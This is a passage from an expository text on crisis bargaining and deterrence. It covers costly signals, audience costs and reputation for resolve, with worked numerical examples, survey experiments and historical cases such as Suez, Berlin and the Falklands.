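If a committed defender could be sure of deterring every challenger, any defender could commit itself, keep the territory and never incur the penalty. An unresolved defender hesitates only because the challenger may act anyway. If one challenger in five wants the territory enough to attack a defender that is certain to fight, an unresolved defender that commits itself expects 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 20 = 20, which is better than the 0 it gets by making no threat. It would decline to threaten only if more than three challengers in five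 were willing to attack. If it would lose 270 instead of 20 by fighting, and even more by backing down after a threat, that limit falls to one in ten. Public threats therefore screen out unresolved leaders only to the extent that war remains possible and would hurt them badly.

The same example shows what a leader gains by tying his hands. If one challenger in five will attack regardless, an unresolved defender would sink up to 24 (0.8 × 30) to look resolved, so a resolved defender has to sink slightly more than 24.

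| | Sunk costs | Tied hands |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved defender's expected payoff | about 44 | 68 |
| Unresolved defender's expected payoff | 0 | 20 |
| Chance of war | 6% | 20% |

Resolved and unresolved defenders both do better with tied hands than with sunk costs, because they lose nothing when the threat works. But war is more likely with tied hands, because one challenger in five attacks and every defender then fights, whereas with sunk costs only the resolved 30 per cent of defenders fight.

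These figures are invented, but Fearon derived the same contrast in a formal model. Leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though being able to do so creates a greater risk of war than using sunk-cost signals. He also found that in equilibrium leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. With tied hands, a resolved leader can set the penalty for backing down as high as he likes, since he doesn't expect to back down. A bluffer who sets the same penalty faces ruin if the challenger acts, and one who makes a milder threat reveals that he is bluffing.

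Leaders sometimes bluff, even though the reasoning in Fearon's model rules it out. Fearon acknowledged this and called it a puzzle. Part of the explanation may be that leaders can't make the penalty for backing down as large as they like.

### Mobilisation as a signal

Fearon gave mobilising troops as an example of sinking costs. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, replied that mobilisation both sinks costs and ties hands. A government pays for it whatever happens, and mobilised troops also improve its chance of winning, which makes fighting more attractive compared with backing down. Fearon had doubted that the expense was large enough to reveal much about a state's resolve. Slantchev argues that the expense matters less than the change in the likely outcome of a war.

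In Slantchev's model, a defender holds territory and decides how much to spend on forces. The challenger sees this and either accepts the situation or mobilises in turn. The defender can then give up the territory or resist, and if it resists, the challenger either attacks or backs down. The defender values the territory at 0.6. The challenger values it at between 0 and 1, and only the challenger knows the exact value.

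In the first of Slantchev's two cases, war would be expensive for the challenger, at 0.35, while the defender spends only 0.07. A challenger that values the territory at less than 0.33 leaves it alone. Any other challenger spends 0.33 on forces, and the defender gives up without a fight. Challengers with values between 0.33 and 0.42 are bluffing, since they would back down if the defender resisted. After seeing the mobilisation, the defender puts the chance of a bluff at 13 per cent. It still gives in, because there is an 87 per cent chance that the challenger would attack, and the challenger's new forces have worsened the defender's prospects in a war. Bluffing therefore occurs in this model, contrary to Fearon's result.

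In the second case, war costs the challenger only 0.01, and the defender spends 0.25. Challengers with values below 0.36 stay out, and those with values above 0.55 spend 0.50, which is enough to make the defender yield. Those in between spend less and fight. The overall chance of war is 19 per cent, rising to 30 per cent once the challenger has mobilised. The dangerous challengers here are the moderately motivated ones, who are willing to fight but not to pay for a force large enough to make the defender yield.

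In the second case, war begins even though the size of the mobilisation has shown the defender exactly how much the challenger values the territory. This seems to contradict the idea that better information prevents war, but the model does not let the two sides divide the territory, which Fearon's 1995 argument suggests they would do at that point. The result about bluffing seems more robust, because it requires only that strong signals be costly, so that resolved states stop short of a level that no bluffer would match.

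### Two more kinds of cost

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, argued that Fearon's two categories, sunk costs and tied hands, cover only half the possibilities. A sender can incur costs before or after it signals, and the total may or may not depend on whether it carries out its threat, which gives four combinations. Sunk costs are incurred before the signal and stay the same whatever the sender does. Tied-hands costs are incurred afterward, and only if the sender fails to carry out its threat.

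Quek calls the third kind instalment costs. The sender will pay them in future whether or not it carries out the threat, as when a country commits to running a base abroad. Quek estimates the upkeep of one NATO nuclear base at about $260 million a year. An opponent may discount such costs because they lie in the future and the sender might stop paying.

The fourth kind, reducible costs, are incurred up front but partly or wholly recovered if the sender carries out its threat. Evacuating civilians and building bomb shelters are expensive and may not help win a battle, but they reduce a government's losses if it goes to war. Quek uses reducible costs to explain why Kennedy's measures in the Berlin crisis of 1961 had puzzled Jervis. The measures, which included a civil defence programme and plans for fallout shelters, were cheap and hardly improved the American military position. In the Cuban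 crisis the following year, shortly before Khrushchev proposed a settlement on 26 October, he received a Soviet intelligence report that American hospitals had been ordered to prepare for casualties. Around the same time, he learned that American forces had gone to a higher state of alert and received a journalist's tip that an invasion of Cuba was near, so it is impossible to measure how much the hospital report influenced his decision.

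Quek tested all four kinds in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults recruited online. Each respondent read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory, and read a description of one kind of cost. The cost was 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". Respondents then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat if Z stayed, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

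| Type of cost | Average rating, cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A high sunk cost made the threat clearly more believable. A high tied-hands cost also helped, but less, and the effect of a high instalment cost over no cost was too small to distinguish from chance. For these three kinds, a low cost made the threat no more believable than no cost. Quek connects this with Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal may reveal that the sender lacks the resolve to send a full one. Quek's main finding is that only reducible costs raised credibility at the low level.

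The apparent advantage of small reducible costs may owe a good deal to wording. Once Z has refused to withdraw, a fully recoverable cost of 10 and a tied-hands cost of 10 give X the same incentive, because in both cases X ends up 10 worse off if it breaks its word. Respondents rated the two almost identically at the low level (4.04 and 4.18) and at the high level (4.95 and 4.91). The ratings differed for threats with zero cost, which scored 3.11 in one experiment and 4.45 in the other, although the only difference between these threats was how the zero cost was described.

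The sunk-cost result also needs care. In Quek's earlier experiments, people played signalling games for money. Senders randomly assigned high resolve were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts, but receivers were no more likely to give way after a costly signal than after a free one. The signal may have been too small, since it cost only 2 on the same ten-point scale. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) reported a more favourable result from surveys of members of the Israeli parliament and the Israeli public. In both groups, sunk costs and tied hands each influenced judgements of how resolved a leader was.

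### Audience costs

Voters are the most studied source of tied hands. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis as a public war of attrition. At each moment, each leader can attack, back down or escalate, and the audience cost of backing down grows as the crisis continues. Suppose fighting would leave a leader 20 units worse off, and each public step adds 5 units to the audience cost. After the fifth step, backing down would leave him 25 units worse off, so he would rather fight. An opponent who sees this and has not yet reached that point himself should back down. If both leaders pass that point before either has learned how far the other will go, they fight.

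Fearon concluded that leaders who answer to a domestic audience, especially democratic ones, can signal their intentions more convincingly. He expected them to win more crises and to make fewer limited probes that they are prepared to abandon. Crises between democracies should go through fewer steps of escalation, because each side learns sooner what the other will do.

Making a threat in public adds little to its credibility unless four conditions hold. The public has to notice the threat and punish the leader for failing to carry it out. The leader has to foresee this punishment, and the opponent has to see that the leader is exposed to it.

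An audience cost is the extra political damage a leader suffers for breaking a threat, apart from any damage caused by the policy itself. Voters may punish a leader for surrendering territory whether or not he had promised to fight for it. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, count only the extra damage, as Fearon did. Much of the argument over the evidence is about whether anyone has isolated it.

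### Whether the public notices

Leaders can partly control how closely the public follows a crisis. In September 1970, the Nixon administration detected the Soviet Union building a submarine support base at Cienfuegos in Cuba. *Bargaining in Public* (Wu 2017) describes how Nixon avoided a public confrontation. Officials had instructions not to confirm press inquiries, and Henry Kissinger played down the matter to reporters. On Fearon's theory, Nixon had given up a source of leverage, but the two governments still reached an agreement.

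Wu concludes that leaders choose how public to make a threat, and that publicity is not a fixed feature of democracy. In Wu's model, moderately accountable leaders make a threat more public to show that their citizens are willing to fight, while highly accountable leaders make it less public to show the same thing. If this is right, counting democracies is a poor way to measure how exposed their leaders were in a particular crisis.

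A leader can also influence how the public judges a retreat it has noticed. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz surveyed Americans about a president who threatened force and did not follow through. Audience costs were much smaller when the president could point to new information that made backing down sensible. Ronald Reagan had such information when his administration dropped a threat against Nicaragua after learning that the Soviet Union was not sending it MiG fighters.

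Survey experiments provide little evidence about whether voters notice broken threats, because the experimenter tells every respondent about the threat and the retreat. Snyder and Borghard suspect that this makes the retreat more prominent than ordinary news coverage would.

### What the public punishes

The best evidence that voters dislike broken threats comes from a 2007 experiment by Tomz, in which respondents read about a country invading its neighbour. Some read that the president stayed out of the conflict from the start. Others read that the president threatened to intervene and then did nothing. The invader succeeded in both versions, so the broken threat was the only difference. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher when the president had made the threat. Asked why they disapproved, people tended to mention inconsistency, lost credibility and incompetence, as audience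 cost theory would suggest.

Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger pointed out in 2016 that Tomz's comparison between a president who stays out of a conflict and one who makes a threat and retreats combines two reasons for disapproval. The second president broke his word, but he also threatened a war, which some respondents opposed in itself. Suppose 60 per cent of people approve of a president who stays out, 50 per cent approve of one who makes a threat and carries it out, and 40 per cent approve of one who makes a threat and retreats. Tomz's method would give an audience cost of 20 points, but half of it would be a penalty for belligerence.

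Kertzer and Brutger ran an experiment that separated disapproval of a leader's inconsistency in backing down from a threat from disapproval of his belligerence in making it. They concluded that the traditional design may overstate how much people care about inconsistency, and that the balance between the two complaints varies with a leader's constituency. A leader pays the penalty for belligerence as soon as he makes the threat, and carrying it out does not win back the lost approval. This penalty therefore works more like a sunk cost and does not tie his hands.

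In historical cases, too, it is hard to tell public anger at a broken threat from anger at the policy itself. Snyder and Borghard looked through crises after 1945 and found no clear case in which a public that had opposed military action punished its leader for not carrying out a threat to use force.

Their best example of an empty ultimatum is the Suez crisis of 1956. Britain and France demanded that Egypt let their troops occupy positions along the canal, and when Egypt refused, they bombed its airfields and landed a small force. They declared a ceasefire within days, after the United States threatened to cut off British access to credit. If voters punish leaders for failing to carry out threats, they should have punished Anthony Eden, the British prime minister.

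The polls suggest that he did not. In September, 49 per cent of British respondents disapproved of giving Egypt an ultimatum and 34 per cent approved. In early November, 44 per cent thought the military action wrong and 37 per cent thought it right. After the ceasefire, 53 per cent agreed with Eden's handling of the crisis. In December, 53 per cent said it had been right to accept the ceasefire and 34 per cent would have continued fighting. Eden resigned in January for health reasons, and his party increased its majority at the next election. In France, satisfaction with the prime minister, Guy Mollet, rose from 29 per cent before the crisis to 39 per cent the following March.

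One objection is that Britain and France did use force, so their voters may have thought the threat at least partly fulfilled. Snyder and Borghard reply that nobody in Britain claimed this, and that in Tomz's experiment a token use of force increased a leader's exposure to public disapproval. The objection still has some weight, because a government that fights and then stops under American pressure has an excuse that a government that only bluffed lacks. Suez is also only one crisis, and nobody can know how popular Eden would have been if he had never issued the ultimatum.

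Wu's account of Barack Obama and Syria fits the same pattern. In 2012 Obama called the use of chemical weapons a red line. A year later, after evidence emerged that the Syrian government had used them against civilians, he called off a planned strike and sought approval from Congress. Some people criticized him, but neither the public nor Congress wanted another intervention in the Middle East.

Jimmy Carter suffered politically for his handling of the Iran hostage crisis. His approval rating rose from 32 to 61 per cent in the weeks after Iranian students seized the American embassy in November 1979. But by January 1980, 58 per cent of Americans thought he should have taken stronger action, and he lost the presidency that November. Snyder and Borghard note that opinion hardened months before April 1980, when he threatened military action to free the hostages. The public had wanted a tougher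 policy all along and would probably have punished him even without the threat.

In a 2000 statistical study, Christopher Gelpi and Joseph Grieco found no sign that audience costs increased the punishment of democratic leaders. Defenders of the theory reply that leaders who expect heavy punishment avoid making threats they may have to abandon, so the heaviest punishment never appears in the record, a selection problem discussed in the next section. Snyder and Borghard accept the point but think it goes too far, because leaders do sometimes abandon their threats, and the consequences can then be observed.

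### Leaders who keep a way out

If leaders valued audience costs as a tool, they would make clear threats that voters could hold them to. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, in a 1977 study of twentieth-century crises, found no threat that created a commitment its maker did not already have. Leaders usually warned of "grave consequences" and left the time, place and nature of the response open. When they issued an unambiguous ultimatum, they had almost always already decided to fight, and sometimes they wanted a pretext. Reiter's 2025 finding about the loose wording of alliance treaties extends this pattern to peacetime.

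In a 2012 study of a dozen crises between great powers, the historian Marc Trachtenberg had trouble finding one in which audience costs played much of a role.

The Fashoda crisis of 1898, in which Britain and France disputed control of the upper Nile, is only an apparent exception. The British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, published his uncompromising diplomatic correspondence, and observers thought that this had locked his government into its position. But he published it after the British public had reacted furiously to the first news of the French advance, and after members of the cabinet had pressed him to stand firm when he was inclined to be more flexible. The main constraint on him was what the public already wanted.

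Supporters of the theory can argue that some of this evidence favours them, since leaders would have less reason to word threats so carefully if breaking them did them no political harm at home. Snyder and Borghard argue instead that leaders are cautious because they want to learn about the opponent before committing themselves and fear being drawn into unnecessary wars. Both explanations are plausible, and vague wording alone isn't enough to tell which is correct. Vague wording does limit what public threats can achieve, because an opponent who can see the loophole has no reason to treat the threat as a commitment.

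### What the opponent sees

A leader who would suffer badly for backing down gains nothing from this if his opponent doesn't know it. Snyder and Borghard doubt that authoritarian governments try to constrain themselves in this way. Psychologists have found that people tend to see an opponent as more united than it is, and to explain its behaviour by its character instead of its circumstances.

During the Suez crisis, the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, paid close attention to British public opinion. He had been planning to go into hiding and fight a guerrilla war but, according to his adviser Mohammed Heikal, dropped the plan after watching film of a mass anti-war rally in Trafalgar Square. Eden's dependence on the public made his threat less believable to Nasser, the opposite of what Fearon's theory implies, because so much of the public opposed carrying it out.

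The political scientist Kenneth Schultz offers a better explanation. He argues that the threatened state watches the opposition party, which has its own reasons to attack the government's foreign policy. If the opposition supports a threat anyway, the country is probably willing to fight, but if it objects, as the Labour Party did over Suez, the threat loses force. On this view, democratic politics still conveys information by exposing what the country is willing to do, even if voters don't care about consistency for its own sake.

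The Israeli survey suggests that politicians can understand tied hands when someone describes the situation to them. But these politicians came from a democracy, and the theory is chiefly about how dictators read democratic threats. Evidence on how dictators read them has come mostly from statistics on who wins disputes. *Audience costs and interstate crises*, by Partell and Palmer, was among the first studies to test Fearon's predictions on data about militarised disputes, and several later studies reported that democracies had an advantage.

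Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser re-examined those studies in a 2012 article. They found that the standard data sets consisted largely of incidents without a coercive threat, such as border clashes and seizures of fishing boats, and did not properly measure whether threats had worked. In a data set Sechser had built of compellent threats, democracies' threats succeeded no more often than those of other states.

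This is strong evidence against the claim that democracies have a general advantage in making threats. It is weaker evidence against audience costs themselves, because some autocrats have audiences too. Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that elites in many authoritarian regimes can punish a leader who backs down. If so, democracies and autocracies would differ little even if audience costs worked in both. Slantchev's model suggests another reason for finding no gap, since any government with an army can commit itself by mobilising, even a dictatorship with no voters to punish it for backing down.

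## What past behaviour tells an opponent

Governments often act as though their behaviour in one dispute will affect how opponents treat them in the next. Harry Truman defended the American intervention in Korea by arguing that inaction would invite aggression elsewhere. In 1975, shortly after the fall of South Vietnam, Cambodia seized the American container ship *Mayaguez*, and Gerald Ford's administration responded with force to show that the United States was still willing to fight. Both presidents were protecting a reputation for resolve, which is others' belief, based on an actor's past behaviour, that it tends to stand firm. Scholars agree that leaders care about this reputation but disagree about how much attention opponents pay to it.

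### How far one episode should move belief

Suppose again that the challenger sees a 0.3 chance that the defender is resolved. In the present dispute, a resolved defender would punish and an unresolved one would not, so the challenger acts unless it puts the chance of resolve above 0.4. It now learns how the defender behaved in an earlier dispute, in which 90 per cent of resolved defenders would have stood firm. So would 30 per cent of unresolved ones, perhaps because the opponent was weaker or fighting would have done them less harm.

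The earlier example of an informative signal used the same proportions, so a firm stand raises the challenger's belief to about 0.56 here too. The effect of a retreat follows from Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. The challenger divides the share of defenders that are resolved and would have retreated by the share of all defenders that would have retreated:

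(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.03 / 0.52 ≈ 0.06.

One firm stand is therefore enough to deter this challenger, while one retreat doesn't change its decision, because with a belief of 0.3 it was going to act anyway. Retreating does more harm to a defender whose threats were working. If the challenger had started with a belief of 0.5, the threat would have deterred it, but a single retreat would lower that belief to about 0.13.

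With these figures, one retreat lowers a defender's credibility more than one firm stand raises it, because unresolved defenders are seven times as likely as resolved ones to retreat, while resolved defenders are only three times as likely as unresolved ones to stand firm. After one retreat and two firm stands, the challenger puts the probability that the defender is resolved at only 0.36, and the defender needs a third firm stand to raise it above 0.4.

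If resolved and unresolved governments would both have stood firm in the earlier dispute, the challenger learns nothing from it and its belief stays at 0.3. A government that defends its own capital reveals little about whether it would defend an ally. Retreating from a far stronger enemy is just as uninformative if a resolved government would have retreated too.

The calculation also assumes that a defender resolved in one dispute is resolved in the other. Suppose instead that the challenger sees only a one-in-three chance that the defender's resolve carries over, and otherwise puts the probability that the defender is resolved at 0.3. A firm stand then raises the challenger's estimate to 0.39, just short of the threshold, and a retreat lowers it to 0.22. Much of the argument about reputation is over how much resolve carries over.

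### Reputation in repeated games

A defender that would rather give in has a reason to stand firm if it expects opponents to study its record. But the economist Reinhard Selten found in 1978 that this is not always rational. In his example, a chain store faces one possible competitor in each of several towns. The store could start a ruinous price war against the first competitor to frighten off the rest, but this strategy fails if everyone knows the payoffs and the number of towns.

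Suppose the unresolved defender from the two-step game faces ten challengers in turn, losing 50 each time it punishes one and 30 each time it holds back. When the tenth acts, there are no later challengers to deter, so the defender holds back. The ninth challenger can work out that the tenth will act whatever happens now. The defender therefore has nothing to gain by punishing the ninth either, and the ninth acts too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier challenger, so all ten act.

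Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that a little doubt is enough to reverse this result. They supposed that challengers see some small chance that the defender actually prefers fighting to giving in. With the payoffs of the two-step game, their solution gives the belief in a resolved defender that is needed to deter each challenger:

| Challengers left, including this one | Belief needed to deter |
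|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.064 |
| 4 | 0.026 |

Each figure is 0.4 times the one above it. If the challengers begin with a belief of 0.3, the first nine refrain and only the tenth challenges. Even with a belief of 0.03, the first seven refrain. In an example from Kreps and Wilson, with a 10 per cent chance of a tough defender and a last-round threshold of one half, challenges start only when three rounds remain.

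Early in the sequence, an unresolved defender would fight any challenge. Fighting leaves it 20 worse off than giving in, but giving in would reveal that it is unresolved, and every later challenger would then challenge it, at a loss of 30 each time. As the end approaches, it has less to protect. With two challengers left and a believed probability of 0.3 that the defender is resolved, an unresolved defender would fight about 64 per cent of the time. The ninth challenger therefore expects punishment with a probability of 0.75 (all the resolved defenders and 64 per cent of the others) and refrains. In the last round an unresolved defender never fights, because it no longer has a reason to protect its reputation.

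In this model, resolved and unresolved defenders would both fight in the early rounds, so a firm stand leaves the opponent's belief that the defender is resolved at 0.3. A retreat, however, proves that the defender is unresolved. A defender that stands firm can deter for years without convincing anyone that it is resolved, because challengers expect it to protect its reputation.

Kreps and Wilson also considered a single opponent that returns repeatedly and has its own reputation to protect. Each side keeps fighting in the hope that the other will give up first, even when both will almost certainly lose from fighting in the short run. In both versions, the players see every earlier move and are unsure only about payoffs. Selten's paradox returns in a later variant, where the defender has a small chance of being able to commit itself to fighting and challengers observe any such commitment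 imperfectly.

Neighbouring states seldom know which dispute will be their last. A leader about to leave office, or an empire that has given up most of its colonies, is closer to the last one. The many-challenger version fits a government that faces several separatist movements. In War on the Rocks' *What American Credibility Myth?*, Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo cite research showing that governments that make concessions to one rebel group are more likely to face further challenges than governments that hold firm.

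### The case for protecting a record

Schelling held that a country's commitments depend on one another, so giving way in one place weakens its threats everywhere. In *Arms and Influence* he argued that the United States had fought in Korea more to save face than to save South Korea, and that it was right to do so because Soviet expectations about American behaviour were at stake. In the strongest version of this view, a state's conduct in a territorial dispute in Asia affects what a different opponent expects of it in Europe.

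Deterrence theorists accepted on logical grounds that a state's past behaviour affects whether opponents believe its threats, long before anyone had tested the idea. The political scientist Paul Huth later supplied some of the evidence in studies of states that tried to protect their allies from attack. He and his co-authors repeatedly found that states that had been conciliatory in one crisis did worse in their next encounter with the same opponent. In a 1997 review of the field, he concluded that a reputation matters most when a state earned it against the same adversary or in the same region.

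Huth's results support a narrower claim than Schelling's. Reputation should be easiest to find when an opponent returns to the same dispute, because that opponent has good reason to remember the last round. Huth's studies also often found that states that had bullied an opponent did worse the next time, although bullying ought to show resolve. Fearon objected that Huth's comparison grouped states that had handled earlier crises well with states that had not faced an earlier crisis.

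### Judging by present power and interests

Other scholars searched the archives for leaders who used an opponent's record in this way, and found few. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing reported in 1977 that statesmen constantly worried about how others would judge their behaviour, but seldom judged an opponent by its past behaviour. Ted Hopf found that Soviet leaders did not conclude from American retreats in the Third World that the United States would retreat in Europe or East Asia.

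Daryl Press's "current calculus" theory, set out in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), holds that leaders judge a threat by asking whether the threatener has the power to carry it out with acceptable losses, and whether its interests in the present dispute justify those losses. In this theory, leaders give little weight to what the threatener did in earlier crises.

Press chose cases in which a bad record should have been most damaging. Britain and France gave way to Germany several times in the 1930s, most famously over Czechoslovakia at Munich in 1938, but Press concluded that German assessments of their credibility followed the military balance and the interests at stake. In a speech to his generals in August 1939, Hitler argued at length that Britain and France were militarily unprepared and had no means of helping Poland. The same speech is often cited as proof that appeasement destroyed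 their credibility, because Hitler called his enemies "little worms" whom he had seen at Munich.

Press has better evidence from the Berlin crises. In November 1958 Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to leave West Berlin, then let the deadline pass. He set another in 1961 and dropped that too. If retreats destroyed credibility, American and British officials should have taken Khrushchev less seriously each time. Press found that they took him more seriously as Soviet nuclear strength grew. During the Cuban Missile Crisis a year later, Kennedy and his advisers still thought an attack on Cuba might lead Khrushchev to move against Berlin.

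These are hard cases for Schelling's view, because the leader, the opponent and the city were the same throughout. Western caution alone would prove little, because when the loss from punishment is a hundred times the gain from acting, even a chance of about 1 per cent that the threat will be carried out is enough to deter. The West's estimate of that chance could have fallen from 30 to 6 per cent without changing anyone's policy. Press's argument rests on what officials said they expected, which is better evidence but doesn't show how they had formed their view of Soviet interests.

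Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's main objection is to this omission. In formal models of reputation, a retreat matters because observers infer from it that the state cares little about the issue or would suffer heavily from fighting. An official who has drawn this inference may later say only that the opponent's interests are weak, without mentioning the retreat. Press conceded that if leaders used an opponent's record to assess its interests, this would be evidence for reputation, but he gave that possibility less attention than explicit references to past behaviour.

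### Explaining behaviour by character or by situation

In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), Jonathan Mercer was sceptical that past behaviour reliably creates a reputation. He argued that it does so only if observers attribute it to the actor's character. If they attribute it to circumstances, they have no reason to expect the same behaviour when circumstances change. Drawing on psychological research, he proposed that people tend to attribute behaviour they dislike to character and behaviour they welcome to circumstances.

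When a rival stands firm, its opponent is displeased and decides that the rival is stubborn by nature. When the rival retreats, the opponent is pleased and credits its own military superiority or the rival's troubles at home. An adversary can therefore gain a reputation for resolve but can hardly lose one. The pattern reverses for allies, because a state usually wants them to stand firm. It attributes their firmness to the situation and their retreats to weak character.

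Applied to an observer who starts at 0.3, and much simplified, the theories make these predictions:

| Theory | Belief after a firm stand | Belief after a retreat |
|---|---|---|
| Schelling: the record carries over | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Press: present power and interests decide | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Mercer, for an adversary | 0.56 | 0.3 |
| Mercer, for an ally | 0.3 | 0.06 |

Mercer tested the theory on crises among the European powers before the First World War and concluded that fighting for a reputation is generally a mistake, because adversaries won't think less of a state for retreating and allies won't think more of it for fighting. He differs most from Schelling in predicting that an adversary's retreat does not invite further challenges.

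### What crisis records leave out

Press and Mercer both studied crises, but reputation may have most of its effect before a crisis begins. Suppose a hundred potential challengers face defenders with a firm record and put the probability that their defender is resolved at 0.56. Another hundred face defenders that have retreated in the past and put it at 0.06. In each group, 60 challengers are moderately keen and refrain from challenging if they put the probability above 0.4, while 40 are very keen and refrain only if they put it above 0.7. Once a crisis starts, every defender mobilises, which persuades half of the moderately keen challengers to give way but none of the very keen ones.

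| | Defenders with a firm record | Defenders that have retreated |
|---|---|---|
| Potential challenges | 100 | 100 |
| Crises that occur | 40 | 100 |
| Crises in which the challenger gives way | 0 | 30 |

A firm record prevented 60 crises, but a historian who looked only at the crises that occurred would not see this. He would find that defenders with a firm record never prevailed, while those that had retreated prevailed three times in ten, and he might conclude that a firm record is useless or even harmful. The opponents who challenge a state with a strong reputation are those its reputation did not deter.

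As with audience costs, the historical record may lack cases of the worst reputational damage, because leaders stand firm where a retreat would cause it. Fearon added that leaders in a crisis concentrate on what they have just learned, such as whether the other side is mobilising. They already knew the other side's past behaviour, so they have less reason to mention it.

Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, for example, its foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, reasoned that Britain since Suez had always settled colonial disputes by negotiation, most recently by giving up Rhodesia. He and the ruling junta were confident that Britain would not fight for the islands. A study that began with the invasion would have recorded Argentine officials saying that Britain cared little about the Falklands, but not the past cases that had led them to think so. The case also counts against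 Mercer, since British retreats seem to have led an adversary to expect another. But the forecast was wrong, and Britain sent a task force and retook the islands.

Selection explains why evidence of reputation might be missing from crisis records, but it doesn't show that reputation matters. To show that, researchers have to compare states that opponents challenged with states they left alone.

### Who gets challenged

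Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo made this comparison in a 2015 statistical study covering 1816 to 2001, a period with 2,332 recorded militarised incidents. For every pair of countries in every year, they checked whether one had started a dispute with the other. They counted a country's reputation as damaged if the country had yielded in an earlier dispute without using force. The damage had full weight in the following year and faded to nothing over a decade. They looked only at disputes that others started, because a country that has backed down may pick a fight to restore its reputation.

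| Comparison | Chance of a new challenge |
|---|---|
| Yielded last year, against not having yielded in ten years | More than twice as high |
| The same, leaving out the opponent to which it yielded | About 60 per cent higher |
| Yielded last year over territory, new challenge over territory | More than 15 times as high |
| No military victory in ten years, against one last year | 50 per cent higher |

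The first figure adjusts for how many disputes the country had recently been in, and without that adjustment it was more than two and a half times. The result held in a different data set of crises and when each pair of countries was compared only with itself at other times. It contradicts Press, and also Mercer's claim that an adversary can retreat without encouraging others.

The study also found limits to Schelling's view. Uninvolved states responded to a retreat, but less strongly than the opponent that had benefited from it. Yielding in disputes over other matters had a far smaller effect on new territorial challenges, and the researchers could not distinguish it from chance. The fifteenfold figure includes the opponent that won the first concession, so it may partly reflect one long quarrel over the same land.

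A correlation of this kind can't prove that challengers learned from the retreat. A government that has become weaker or more divided may both yield and attract challenges, even if nobody learns anything from its yielding. Comparing the same pair of countries over time removes permanent differences between pairs, but not changes like these. The result for victories is also doubtful, because a state that has just won a war has demonstrated its strength as well as its resolve. However, in other statistical work, Vesna Danilovic found that a state's interests in a dispute predicted the success of deterrence better than its reputation did.

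### What people infer in experiments

An experimenter can vary a country's record while holding everything else constant. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth ran two such experiments with Americans recruited online for *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics* (2018). In the first, in August 2014, 1,804 people read about a territorial dispute between Country A and Country B. The text randomly varied whether A had stood firm or backed down in earlier crises with B, whether it had done so under its current leader or a previous one, whether its leader had complete control over foreign policy or very little, and the balance of power. Respondents then estimated the chance that A would back down.

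The second experiment, in February 2015, used a detailed scenario of a confrontation between the United States and Iran, adapted from a war game at the Brookings Institution, an American research institute. In the scenario, Iran had left talks on its nuclear programme, terrorists it backed had killed Americans, and the United States had blockaded the Strait of Hormuz.

| | Country A | Iran |
|---|---|---|
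| Estimated chance of standing firm, after past retreats | 35% | 32% |
| Estimated chance of standing firm, after past firmness | 80% | 66% |
| Extra effect of the record if the same leader is in power and has little influence | 16 points | 5 points |
| Extra effect if the same leader is in power and has great influence | 24 points | 11 points |

Past behaviour moved the estimate by 45 percentage points in the abstract case and 34 in the Iranian one. In the abstract case, it had about the same effect whichever country was stronger, which counts against the idea that people judge resolve by present power alone. But respondents had little information beyond the text, which stated the record plainly, whereas leaders have to find the relevant precedents among a mass of other information. Renshon and colleagues put more weight on the existence and direction of the effect than on its size.

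Their design also can't test Mercer's asymmetry, because every respondent read about a country that had either stood firm or retreated, and none read about a country with no record. The 45-point gap could come from firmness raising the estimate, from retreat lowering it, or from both.

*How Do Observers Assess Resolve?* (Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo, 2019) used a conjoint experiment, which describes countries by many features at once and varies each at random so that researchers can measure its separate influence. Ordinary Americans relied heavily on capabilities, stakes, costly signals and past actions when judging a country's resolve, behaving, in the researchers' phrase, like "intuitive deterrence theorists". On this evidence, Press was right that power and interests matter, but observers also take past behaviour into account.

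The same respondents saw democracies as less resolved than autocracies, and so did elite decision makers in a follow-up study. Audience cost theory predicts the opposite, but the result fits the finding that democracies' threats succeed no more often than those of other states.

Studies that use invented countries can't show how people judge a state they already know. In *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?*, Chubb, Yoxon and colleagues (2026) surveyed 13,051 people in 11 Indo-Pacific countries in 2022. Respondents imagined an accidental clash, usually at sea, between their own country and China. China then demanded the arrest of the commander from their country and privately threatened economic punishment and, if necessary, force. On average, respondents put the chance that China would use force at 64.2 per cent, that it would impose serious economic punishment at 64.4 per cent,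 and that it would eventually back down at 47.4 per cent.

National averages did not follow China's record closely. Respondents rated economic punishment and force almost equally likely, although China has punished many countries economically in recent years and has fought no large war since 1979. Vietnam, India and the Philippines have all experienced Chinese force or seizures of territory. Vietnamese respondents put the chance of force at 68.0 per cent, but Filipinos put it at 63.3 and Indians at only 57.9. The highest figure, 69.0, came from New Zealand. These are raw averages, and the Indian scenario took place on a land border, so they don't rule out an effect of past force, but they suggest that it is much smaller than in the experiments with Country A.

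Feelings mattered about as much as perceived power. People who disliked China rated its resolve higher than people who liked it did. This roughly fits Mercer's view that observers readily see an adversary as resolute by character. But a survey taken at one time can't separate cause from effect, and people may dislike China because they consider it unyielding. Chubb and colleagues warn that a government's efforts to look resolved may impress mainly those already hostile to it, and harden their opposition to compromise.

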